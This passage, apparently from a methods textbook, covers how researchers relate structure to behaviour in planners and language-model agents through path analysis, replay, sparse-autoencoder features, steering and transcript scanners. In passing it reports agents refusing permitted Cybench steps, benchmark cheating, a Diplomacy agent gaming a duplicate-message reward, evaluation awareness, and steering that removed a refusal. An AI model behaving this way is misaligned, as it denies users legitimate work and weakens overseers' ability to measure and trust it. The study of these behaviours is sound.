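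### An unmeasured cause

This conclusion could be wrong. Suppose the terrain also differs between runs and nobody has recorded it. Rough ground could slow the bulldozers, causing the planner to replan and fires to take longer to contain, even if replanning itself has no effect on the time.

| Influence | Estimate without terrain | True strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wind on plans | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wind on time, directly | 0.2 | 0.5 |
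| Plans on time | 0.6 | 0 |
| Terrain on plans | not measured | 0.6 |
| Terrain on time | not measured | 0.75 |

If wind and terrain are unrelated, the true strengths produce exactly the same three correlations. For example, wind contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the correlation between plans and time, and terrain contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, for a total of 0.7. More runs would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not correct it.

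The total effect of wind is 0.5 in both columns. An experimenter who sets the wind independently of the terrain can measure that total correctly. The unmeasured cause distorts only how that total is divided into direct and indirect effects.

Cohen and colleagues mentioned that an unmeasured variable could produce an apparent effect, but set the possibility aside. Their later paper, *Two Algorithms for Inducing Structural Equation Models from Data* (Cohen, Gregory and colleagues, 1995), states that the causal interpretation assumes there are no such variables.

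The correlations do not show which way the arrows point either. A fire that burns longer gives the planner more time to replan, so the arrow between plans and time might point the other way. With three measurements and an arrow between each pair, every arrangement without a loop fits the correlations perfectly. Columbia Public Health's guide *Path Analysis* states more generally that a good fit does not validate the hypothesis in the diagram. The analyst has to get the directions from other information, such as the order of events or knowing that an experimenter set one of the variables.

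### The Phoenix path model

The group had an idea of the mechanism in Phoenix before it drew any arrows. Cohen, Lesser and Hart explain in *Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving* that the fireboss has to give each bulldozer a new task for every segment of fireline. If the fireboss processes requests slowly or many arrive at once, bulldozers wait and the line falls behind. The fire may then reach the unfinished line, so the fireboss has to replan, which takes more processing time. In the worst case, the new plans keep failing for the same reason, a pattern the group called thrashing.

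The path model used data from 215 simulated fires. It included wind speed, the fireboss's thinking speed relative to the fire, the first plan it tried, the number of plans, the length of fireline and the time to contain the fire. In the model, the number of plans had a direct effect of 0.287 on the time and an indirect effect, through the length of fireline, of 0.843 × 0.506 ≈ 0.427. If the model is right, replanning prolongs a fire partly by making the bulldozers dig more line, and this extra digging adds more time than all the other effects of replanning combined.

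The choice of first plan shows how influences can partly cancel:

| Path from first plan to time | Strength |
|---|---|
| Through number of plans | −0.432 × 0.287 = −0.124 |
| Through fireline | 0.219 × 0.506 = 0.111 |
| Through number of plans, then fireline | −0.432 × 0.843 × 0.506 = −0.184 |
| Total | −0.197 |

The actual correlation was −0.193. An analyst who looked only at that number would see a weak relation and miss the fact that the first plan affected the time in opposite ways. (The signs depend on how the group converted the names of the plans into numbers.)

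Cohen and colleagues judged the model by comparing the correlations it implied with the real ones:

| Measurement | Estimated correlation with time | Actual correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.118 | −0.053 |
| Thinking speed | −0.488 | −0.484 |
| Number of plans | 0.704 | 0.718 |
| First plan | −0.197 | −0.193 |
| Length of fireline | 0.765 | 0.755 |

Four of the five are very close, and the group considered the model good. But it had estimated the strengths from the same data, so close agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction on new fires would be. The estimate for wind speed also has the wrong sign.

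Some parts of the model are more trustworthy than others. The group set the wind and the thinking speed, so it had experimental evidence about their total effects. It did not set the number of plans or the length of fireline, so estimates of their effects could be wrong for the reasons given in the terrain example.

Path analysis of this kind also assumes that relationships are linear. Cohen, Lesser and Hart report that the time to contain a fire did not increase linearly as thinking slowed, so a single number for the strength of that effect is at best an average over the settings they tried.

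Even a correct path model would not identify a fault in the code. In a workshop paper also called *Automating Path Analysis for Building Causal Models from Data*, Cohen, Ballesteros and colleagues (1993) argue that a causal model must include a system's architecture, its environment and its task. But a variable such as "number of plans" depends on many parts of Phoenix, including the code that detects failures and the plans themselves. A designer can use the path model to narrow the search to replanning, but must then find the responsible part.

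### Automatic search for causes

Five measurements allow 20 possible arrows and therefore 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible diagrams, including those with loops. The group wrote a program to search them. It started with the time to contain the fire and added one arrow at a time, always making the change that looked best. It considered 6,856 models of Phoenix in four hours.

Its two best models correctly placed wind speed before replanning and fireline, but both left out the influence of thinking speed on replanning and of replanning on fireline. These two influences are central to the bottleneck explanation.

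Both models also had an arrow from wind speed to thinking speed, which made no sense because the experimenters had set both. The group investigated this false arrow and found a flaw in the experiment, a sampling bias that had made the two vary together. The same bias might explain the wrong sign for wind in the hand-built model, if the fires with stronger wind tended to have a faster fireboss.

To find out how often the program succeeded, the group built 60 models and tested the program on artificial data from each, using four sample sizes. The search found the true model in 109 of the 240 trials. "Found" seems to mean only that the program considered the true model, because even in those 109 trials its top-ranked model scored higher on average than the true model and shared only 54% of the true model's links. Increasing the sample size from 10 to 100 did not make the top-ranked models more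 similar to the true ones, so noise was probably not the main problem.

The workshop paper attributes the pattern to the scoring rule, which gave higher scores to models that explained a larger share of the variation in the outcome. Adding an arrow never reduces that share, so the rule favoured diagrams with too many arrows, especially ones in which everything points directly at the outcome.

Cohen and colleagues compared their approach with an algorithm by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma, which can sometimes detect a hidden common cause. It looks for variables that become independent once the analyst takes others into account. For example, if wind affects time only through replanning, wind and time would be independent among runs with the same number of plans. Certain combinations of these independent relationships imply that two variables share an unmeasured cause. The algorithm would not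 help in the terrain example, because all three measurements remain related whichever one the analyst holds constant, so it could not determine what any of the links meant.

Columbia Public Health advises against using path analysis to develop a model from data, and recommends it only for testing a model the analyst already has. That seems too strict for exploration, since the false wind arrow turned out to be useful, but it is sound advice for anyone inclined to treat the result of a search as an established cause.

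### Changing one part of the program

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove or alter one component, rerun the program and compare the results. In the terrain example, the designer could limit the planner to two plans per fire and run both versions on the same set of fires, so that terrain affects them equally even if nobody has measured it. If replanning had an effect of 0.6, fires that would otherwise need more plans should end sooner under the limit. If it had no effect, the limit would make no difference.

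In *Failure Recovery*, Howe and Cohen (1991) altered Phoenix in this way. In one experiment they compared two strategies for selecting recovery methods. In another they compared the original set of methods with a redesigned set. Their model predicted that the redesigned set would have a lower expected cost, so the experiment tested the model as well as the new methods.

The thinking-speed experiment was also an intervention, although it changed a setting instead of removing a component. The group predicted that Phoenix would perform worse with a slower fireboss, and it did. This is good evidence that thinking speed matters, but the bottleneck is only one possible reason. A better test of the bottleneck would let the fireboss assign several segments of fireline at once. If waiting bulldozers are the problem, slow thinking should then do less harm.

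Removing a component does not always give a clear comparison. If a designer deletes the route-change action, Phoenix will choose another recovery action when a bulldozer falls behind, so the experiment compares route changes with whatever replaces them. Deleting a component may also crash the program, which shows only that other code depended on that component.

#### Redundant parts

Removing one component may have almost no effect because another does the same job. Suppose the planner checks a bulldozer's fuel before sending it out, and the bulldozer calls the fuel truck by itself when its tank is low. These are invented shares of runs in which a tank runs empty:

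| | Bulldozer can call the truck | Bulldozer cannot call |
|---|---|---|
| Planner checks fuel | 5% | 6% |
| Planner does not check | 6% | 40% |

Removing either safeguard alone raises the rate by one percentage point, which might be mistaken for chance, but removing both raises it by 35 points. A designer who tested the safeguards one at a time could easily conclude that neither was necessary and delete both.

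The solution is to test combinations of components, but their number grows quickly. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. The traces and the code may show which components respond to the same failure, and the designer can start with those.

#### Interacting parts

A component can also help in some conditions and do harm in others. If replanning rescues failing plans but overloads a slow fireboss, the success rates might look like this (again invented):

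| | With replanning | Without replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast fireboss | 80% | 60% |
| Slow fireboss | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 55% | 55% |

Removing replanning makes no difference on average, but the designer should keep it for a fast fireboss and restrict it for a slow one. An experimenter who tested only one thinking speed would have found a large effect and might have wrongly expected it at other speeds.

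### Choosing a method

The methods require different knowledge of the program and answer different questions:

| Method | What researchers need | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Failure recovery analysis | Readable plans and some idea of which structures are vulnerable | A specific mechanism that could produce the failure, and a possible repair |
| Path analysis | Measurements of all important common causes, correct arrows and roughly linear effects | How strongly each measured factor affects the others |
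| Changing a component | A way to change it without breaking the rest, and comparable runs | Whether the change affects the outcome under the tested conditions |

Path analysis adds little to a question such as whether to recalculate fuel after route changes, because the designer can read the plans, make the change and run the same fires again. It is more useful when researchers have dozens of measurements and don't yet know which part of the program to examine, as long as they treat its arrows as hypotheses to test by experiment.

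Experiments don't have to take much time or effort if the program runs in a simulator, but a designer can't test every possible change. Reading the plans helps the designer choose which changes to test. Phoenix's designers could do this because people had written the plans, whereas nobody writes a trained network's weights by hand.

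## Relating structure to behaviour in language-model agents

Relating structure to behaviour means different things for the two parts of a language-model agent, its scaffold and its network. People write the scaffold by hand, so researchers can look for the tool, prompt, message or piece of code that produces a pattern, as Howe did with the plans in Phoenix. The network consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and reading them wouldn't show which ones lead an agent to claim a success it didn't achieve. Researchers first have to find units of the network's activity that a person can interpret, and then investigate whether those units affect what the agent does.

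### Comparing scaffolds

The simplest way to study a scaffold is to compare *cohorts*, groups of runs that share a property. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 web tasks to three multi-agent frameworks, all using the same language model. They recorded 171 failures with AG2, 184 with CrewAI and 181 with Magentic-One.

Some of that difference could be due to chance, and the rest would be hard to explain because the frameworks differ in many ways. AG2's agents hold conversations, CrewAI's follow a set process, and Magentic-One has an "orchestrator" agent that plans the work and assigns it to the others.

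Changing one component is more informative. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not process PDF files. They fixed both problems, and their debugging method then solved three tasks it had previously been stuck on. But they made the two changes together and chose them after studying failures on the same set of tasks, so the result doesn't show how much either change would help on other tasks.

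### Replaying a run from a chosen step

Two runs of the same agent on the same task may diverge at the first step, which makes whole runs hard to compare. In *counterfactual replay*, researchers restore a recorded run to a chosen step, change one thing there, and let the agent continue.

Having a language model read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure would take fewer resources, but it may be unreliable. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found that models from different families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest models also flagged mistakes in nearly all the successful runs they read (8 of 10 and 10 of 10). People find the task difficult too. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs that earlier researchers had labelled by hand and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those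 14 runs, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive mistake.

DoVer therefore treats the named step as a hypothesis and tests it:

1. A language model reads the transcript and splits it into attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names the step and the agent that it considers responsible, with a reason.
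3. The model writes an edit that should correct the mistake, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator sent to another agent.
4. DoVer restores the saved state at that step, inserts the edit and lets the system continue. It does this three times, because the same edit can lead to different results.

Ma and colleagues count a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. They count it as refuted if fewer than two succeed and the agents in at least two replays carried out the edit but made little or no progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edit.

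In one task, the system had to find out when a particular train was due at Pompano Beach. The hypothesis was that the run failed because the web-browsing agent did not find a data file, so the edit added an instruction to open that file. The agent did so and the replays still failed, which refuted the hypothesis. The agent had already opened the file in the original run.

The main tests used Magentic-One on questions from two benchmarks, AssistantBench and GAIA:

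| Tasks | Attempts edited | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

With a system built in AG2, 49% of replays on school mathematics problems succeeded. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that prompt for a critique of the final answer and then a revision, but neither rescued any of the 26 failed runs on the mixed GAIA tasks. Neither method replays the run from the same step without an edit, so these comparisons don't show how many runs would have recovered anyway.

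### Recovery without a repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this directly. Their agents worked in a simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The team collected 62 failures on tasks where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts. Thirteen language models then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. Canale and Soulis scored each proposal as

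causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

with five replays for each rate. The second term works like a placebo in a medical trial.

Replaying the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps succeeded 27.7% of the time. If each of the three replays in a DoVer test had that chance of succeeding without help from the edit, at least two would succeed in about 19% of tests, and a false hypothesis would then count as validated. The chance was probably lower on DoVer's harder tasks, where only 17.6% of the edited replays succeeded, but it is unclear how many of those successes the edits caused.

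The best model in the study, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, although none of the differences between the thirteen models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accounting for the placebo can change how two models compare. Replays with DeepSeek V4 Pro's proposals succeeded more often than those with Claude Opus 5.5's (53.2% against 45.5%), but the two models had almost the same causal repair (42.3 and 42.9 points).

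In one run, an agent calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries but failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Here are four of the proposed repairs:

| Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (Grok 4.7) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up one order (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
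| Step 34: look up another order (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The first two repairs act at different steps, and both seem to help. A failure can therefore have several points at which one change would prevent it, and there may be no single step that caused it. Five replays are also very few for judging one proposal. If the lookup at step 34 made no difference, all three successes would still occur in the replays with the lookup in 10 of the 120 possible arrangements, or about 8% of the time.

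Luan and colleagues compared replay with restarting the task from the beginning. Their system returns the recorded model and tool replies up to a chosen step, then inserts a correction. With one correction per failure, it repaired 108 of 536 failures. The best of three methods that rerun the whole task repaired 37, with up to three attempts per failure. Some of those 37 successful reruns may have avoided the original mistake by luck, since a complete rerun also changes the steps before the mistake.

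### Faithful replays and other designs

A replay is a fair comparison only if the restored state matches the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program, not a language model, continued from each of 24 saved states. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

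The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched. An engineer who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the error. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, but a language model might respond differently to an unexpected tool failure. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by using an environment without randomness and checking that every recorded action produced the same result when repeated.

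Researchers have used replay in several other ways. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose again at one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches for a minimal change that turns a failure into a success. *AgenTracer* (2025) also inserts faults into successful runs. If a run then fails, the researchers know that the fault they inserted is the decisive error. They used over 2,000 labelled runs to train a model that locates errors by reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe AgentDebug as restarting the agent from the critical step with feedback, but the AgentDebug paper doesn't state how it restores the run.

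All these methods can connect a failure to a message, an action or a plan, but they don't explain why the network wrote that message.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because networks appear to represent more concepts than the list has places. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of *features*. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two steps as

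a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the original list, a contains one activation for each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ is close to x and most activations are zero.

Suppose the list has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The autoencoder can describe the activity (2, 2) as twice the first feature plus twice the second, or as twice the third. Training favours the description that uses fewer features. If the third feature is active mainly on text about refunds, we can reasonably guess that it represents refunds.

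Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers have to label them afterwards. Jiang and colleagues showed a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and asked it to describe what the first ten have in common. Their autoencoder had 65,536 features and used activations from one layer of the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

### Features as exploratory variables

Features can be the columns of a table like those that Igor analysed. Each row is a text, and each column records whether a feature was active anywhere in that text. Suppose a feature labelled "asks for clarification" is active in 300 of 1,000 replies from one model and in 100 of 1,000 from another, a difference of 20 percentage points. Calculating this difference for every feature and sorting the results gives a list of possible differences between the models without anyone having to propose them in advance.

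Jiang and colleagues obtained the features by passing every text through the same "reader" model, Llama, regardless of which model had written it. This works even when a company keeps its model's weights secret. But the features describe the text and come from the reader's network, not from the network that produced the behaviour.

In a comparison that used the method on replies to 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other models. Another comparison covered five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and personalised offers of further help began with GPT-4.1.

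The team also searched 10,000 examples from the training data of the model Tulu-3 for features of prompts that occurred together with features of answers. Mathematical prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope", because many of the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. It also used it for some programming questions, mainly those that had several parts and involved a character.

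#### Features or a language model's description

A simpler method is to show a language model pairs of replies and ask how they differ. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this cost two to eight times as much as using features and found smaller differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the simpler method and found the two methods about equally accurate.

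Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured success. Jiang and colleagues looked at how much more often one model showed a behaviour than the other. If a proposed difference applies to a share f of the prompts, and correctly identifies the model in a share c of those, this measure equals

f × c − f × (1 − c) = f × (2c − 1)

A difference that appears in 10% of prompts and is always right therefore scores 10 points, the same as one that appears in every prompt and is right 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues reported f and c separately, using 500 prompts held out from the search.

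They compared three pairs of models. In two of the pairs, one model had received extra training to give it a known peculiarity.

| Models compared | Found by both methods | Found only by the language model | Found only by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers; invented facts | Promotion of aggressive growth strategies |
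| Gemma, before and after training to assume a female user | Shorter, less detailed answers | Invented facts | Odd patterns at the ends of texts |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | None reported | An explicit increase in mathematical notation |

The language model's descriptions of behaviour tended to be general, such as "tables", while the features corresponded to particular words and symbols, such as the characters that draw tables. Simple counts confirmed some of these findings. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older Gemini version's replies and 13.9% of the newer version's. The retrained Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 before retraining, a difference an analyst could have found by measuring length alone.

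Neither method detected that the retrained Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could bring out this assumption, and even those rarely did.

#### Stages of training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses features to study how an agent changes as it learns. The team trained a Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and sometimes betray one another. They took about 262,000 features from a reader model and looked for those that became more or less common during training. They also grouped related features, and had language models summarise the games and propose changes.

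The researchers tested each proposal by giving three language models one short passage from early in training and one from late, and asking which came first. A proposal passed if giving it to the models significantly improved their answers. Three experts on Diplomacy agents had separately rated how helpful the proposals seemed.

| Source of the proposals | Average expert rating (0 to 1) | Proposals that passed |
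|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 0.90 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 (90%) |

The experts preferred the summaries, but the summaries did worst in the test, partly because the passages were only 250 tokens long. A summary might describe an alliance that develops over a whole game, which such a short passage would seldom show.

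A second study, with 32 participants, produced mixed results for features too. Telling people that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" improved their accuracy by 52 percentage points. Telling them about its use of foreign languages reduced accuracy by 28 points, because several of the pairs contained no foreign language.

Features also gave an early warning about a second training run that never improved. They distinguished it from the successful run at the sixth batch of games, whereas the rewards didn't diverge until the ninth. The warning came from one feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase of the game. An engineer might have noticed the same difference by counting calls to that tool, but would have needed a reason to count them.

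The search also showed that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages, because it received a small reward for each one. While investigating this, the team noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

### Comparing two networks from the inside

Researchers who want to relate a difference in behaviour to the networks need features from the models they are studying. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two networks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, so that those features could represent only that model's activations. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, recorded while both models processed the same text.

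When researchers compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a model from DeepSeek, they found a feature in GPT-OSS connected with refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about beforehand. In other comparisons, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. These were less surprising because earlier work had led them to look for political features.

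Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan in two or three. An analyst who trains only one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference. Even when a feature is exclusive to Qwen, Llama may represent the same concept in another way.

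### Features that track a behaviour without causing it

A feature may be active whenever a behaviour occurs and still have no influence on it. Features from a reader model cannot have influenced the behaviour, because they belong to a different network from the one that produced it. They can only suggest causes for researchers to test by other means.

Yan and colleagues ran one such test by adding ten of the behaviours they had found to the instructions of an untrained agent. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report ten games per condition and a p-value of 0.006, but the averages and spreads they give produce that p-value only with twenty games per condition. With ten, it would be slightly above 0.05. The agent received all ten behaviours together, so the experiment cannot show which ones helped.

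Researchers can test whether a feature inside the model causes a behaviour by *steering* the model, which means adding the feature's direction to the network's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the copyright feature, GPT-OSS stopped refusing. When they added it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. These results are much better evidence that the feature causes refusals than the fact that it is active during them.

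Other features failed the same test. One in Qwen was clearly active on text about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and one in Llama on text about Native American conflicts, but steering them had no consistent effect on what the models wrote. A feature can therefore have a readable label without consistently affecting the model's output.

A successful steering experiment shows that strengthening or weakening a feature can change behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in several ways at once, just as a planner may have two safeguards against running out of fuel. Steering can also have unintended effects. Without its copyright feature, GPT-OSS became much less coherent and usually invented the requested text instead of reciting it.

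A feature's label may also be wrong. A feature that seems to represent careful reasoning might only respond to words such as "therefore". Researchers can test this by inserting such words into unrelated text and checking whether the feature becomes active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) combines this test with steering and uses a language model to try to disprove each interpretation.

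### Studying behaviour without opening the system

Some researchers think it is better to start with behaviour than with the network. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, argue that psychologists have had the same difficulty explaining human behaviour for 150 years, because they cannot observe mental processes directly. They have still built good models of memory, attention and language by controlling what people see and measuring what they do. An AI system's inner workings are available, at least to its developers, but reading all the parameters of some image classifiers would take a person more than 50 years.

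Franciscus Donders provided an early example in 1868, when he used response times to separate stages of thought. To use invented figures, suppose people take 0.20 seconds to press a button when any light appears, and 0.29 seconds when they must choose a button according to the light's colour. If the tasks are otherwise alike, recognising the colour and choosing a button together take about 0.09 seconds, although nobody has observed either process.

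Taylor and Taylor, who place their proposal within the machine behaviour programme, insist on experiments that could prove a causal explanation wrong. If a bank's AI rejects a loan, an experimenter should change the variables on which the applicant scored low and see whether the decision changes, rather than only report the low scores.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) starts with an explanation of an agent's failure and creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the rest. For example, if an agent analyses data correctly but never saves the CSV file that the user requested, a new task might require a database query and a JSON file. If the agent doesn't save that file either, it probably has a general problem delivering results rather than one specific to CSV files.

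Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues placed the same wrong claim either in a model's own reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. Just by moving the text, the experimenters learned something about the models that they could not have learned from a list of features.

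Each approach also misses things. Inspecting the network could not have revealed the missing scroll tool in Magentic-One, because the fault was in the scaffold. The crosscoder pointed to GPT-OSS's copyright refusals before Jiralerspong and Bricken had thought to test for them. An outside experimenter could easily have measured those refusals, but only after deciding to ask for copyrighted text. Kempf and colleagues think access to the network might also have exposed Gemma's hidden assumption about its user, although they did not test this.

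People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and so may models. Taylor and Taylor present experiments as a complement to other methods, and researchers are likely to need both to study this effect. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems became more formal and more visibly structured. They could measure this change from the answers alone because they controlled whether the model was told. If a model recognises a test without being told, its answers alone may not reveal that it has done so. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used comparisons of model internals to follow how such awareness emerged while training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

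## Reading, searching and classifying transcripts

Researchers who study an agent from the outside learn about it mostly from its transcripts, and they usually have far more than they can read. A benchmark of 100 tasks with ten runs each produces millions of tokens (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*). Even one run can be too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single run of almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Analysts therefore read a sample and use software to search or sort the rest.

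### Choosing transcripts to read

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) advises researchers to look at transcripts manually before building any automatic tool, and notes that many are tempted to skip this step.

A random sample is the simplest choice and gives a representative view of common behaviours, but it is less useful for finding rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that 50 random transcripts contain no example is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An analyst would have to read about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%.

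Dubois and colleagues therefore also recommend picking transcripts by outcome, length and other recorded properties. These are some of their suggestions, with examples of what an analyst might find:

| Transcripts to read | Possible discovery |
|---|---|
| Successes after suspiciously few steps | A shortcut that the task's designers did not intend |
| Failures on tasks the model should be able to solve | A missing tool or an unclear instruction |
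| Runs that ended close to a limit on steps or tokens | A limit that is too tight, or an agent stuck in a loop |
| Tasks with very different scores on repeated attempts | The step at which good and bad runs diverge |
| Hard tasks solved by a model that fails easier ones | A solution left where the agent could find it |

Analysts can't use a targeted sample directly to estimate how common a behaviour is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs are suspiciously quick successes, and an analyst reads 20 of those and 20 of the other 960. The analyst finds a shortcut in ten of the quick successes and one of the others, which is 11 of 40 transcripts, or 27.5%. Applying each group's rate to all the runs in that group gives an estimate of 20 + 48 = 68 runs, or 6.8% of the total. The estimate of 48 depends on a single transcript, so the true figure could easily be much lower or higher.

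Analysts can cover more runs by reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or the few messages on either side of an event such as an error. However, an agent that goes wrong in the middle and recovers will appear to have made no mistakes.

### From a low score to a scanner

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their advice with an evaluation on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, where scores were unexpectedly low. The team read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that some agents had declined to take a key step because it was "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway through. Refusals score zero, just as failed attempts do, so the scores might have understated what the models could do.

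To find out how common this was, the team built a *scanner*, a tool that automatically detects one kind of event in transcripts. The first version flagged any message from the model that contained "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry". It found a few cases, but the team's reading showed that it missed others. Models refused in many different ways, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords.

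Keywords can also flag too much. For example, a search for "sorry" to find refusals would flag an agent that writes "Sorry, I mistyped the address". Keywords work much better on text that software produces in a fixed form, such as the error message "command not found".

The team then defined four categories and had a language model assign one of them to each transcript:

| Category | Definition |
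|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | The agent refuses to some extent but still makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without explicitly refusing |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

The language model had to read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A scanner that stopped at the first refusal could not distinguish a partial refusal from a critical one.

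When the team tried the scanner on a few transcripts, the language model sometimes continued solving the puzzle instead of classifying the attempt, so they rewrote the prompt to make the classification task clearer. The scanner also had to explain each label and cite the supporting messages. This makes mistakes easier to catch, since language models sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

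### Validating a scanner

To *validate* a scanner, researchers compare its labels with labels they trust, usually from people. Two measures are common. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour, and *recall* is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

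Dubois and colleagues validated the scanner on 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. It reached an F1 of 0.998 on whether the agent refused at all. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time, making about four mistakes.

These scores are excellent, but they apply to one scanner and one mix of transcripts. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4. It advises researchers to validate again whenever they change the model, so it is unclear how well a GPT-5 scanner would do.

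The mix matters because researchers often fill a validation set with examples of every category, including rare ones. If F1 has its usual meaning here, a score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts is possible only if the scanner correctly flagged at least 200 refusals. Few behaviours are that common in ordinary runs. The next table follows an invented scanner that flags 99% of real refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other runs:

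| | Validation set | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 400 | 10,000 |
| Real refusals | 200 | 20 |
| Real refusals flagged | 198 | about 20 |
| Other runs flagged | 2 | about 100 |
| Precision | 99% | about 17% |

The scanner is equally good in both columns, but most of its flags are wrong when refusals are rare. The cheating that CAISI found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified was about this rare, so it mattered that people checked each apparent case.

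Refusal is also easier to recognise than some other behaviours. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used fixed rules to sort language models' wrong answers into six types of failure. People then labelled 300 of these answers without seeing the rules' labels. They disagreed with one another about 87 and settled those separately. The rules matched the final human labels on only 154 of the 300 answers (51%).

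Some of those matches would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

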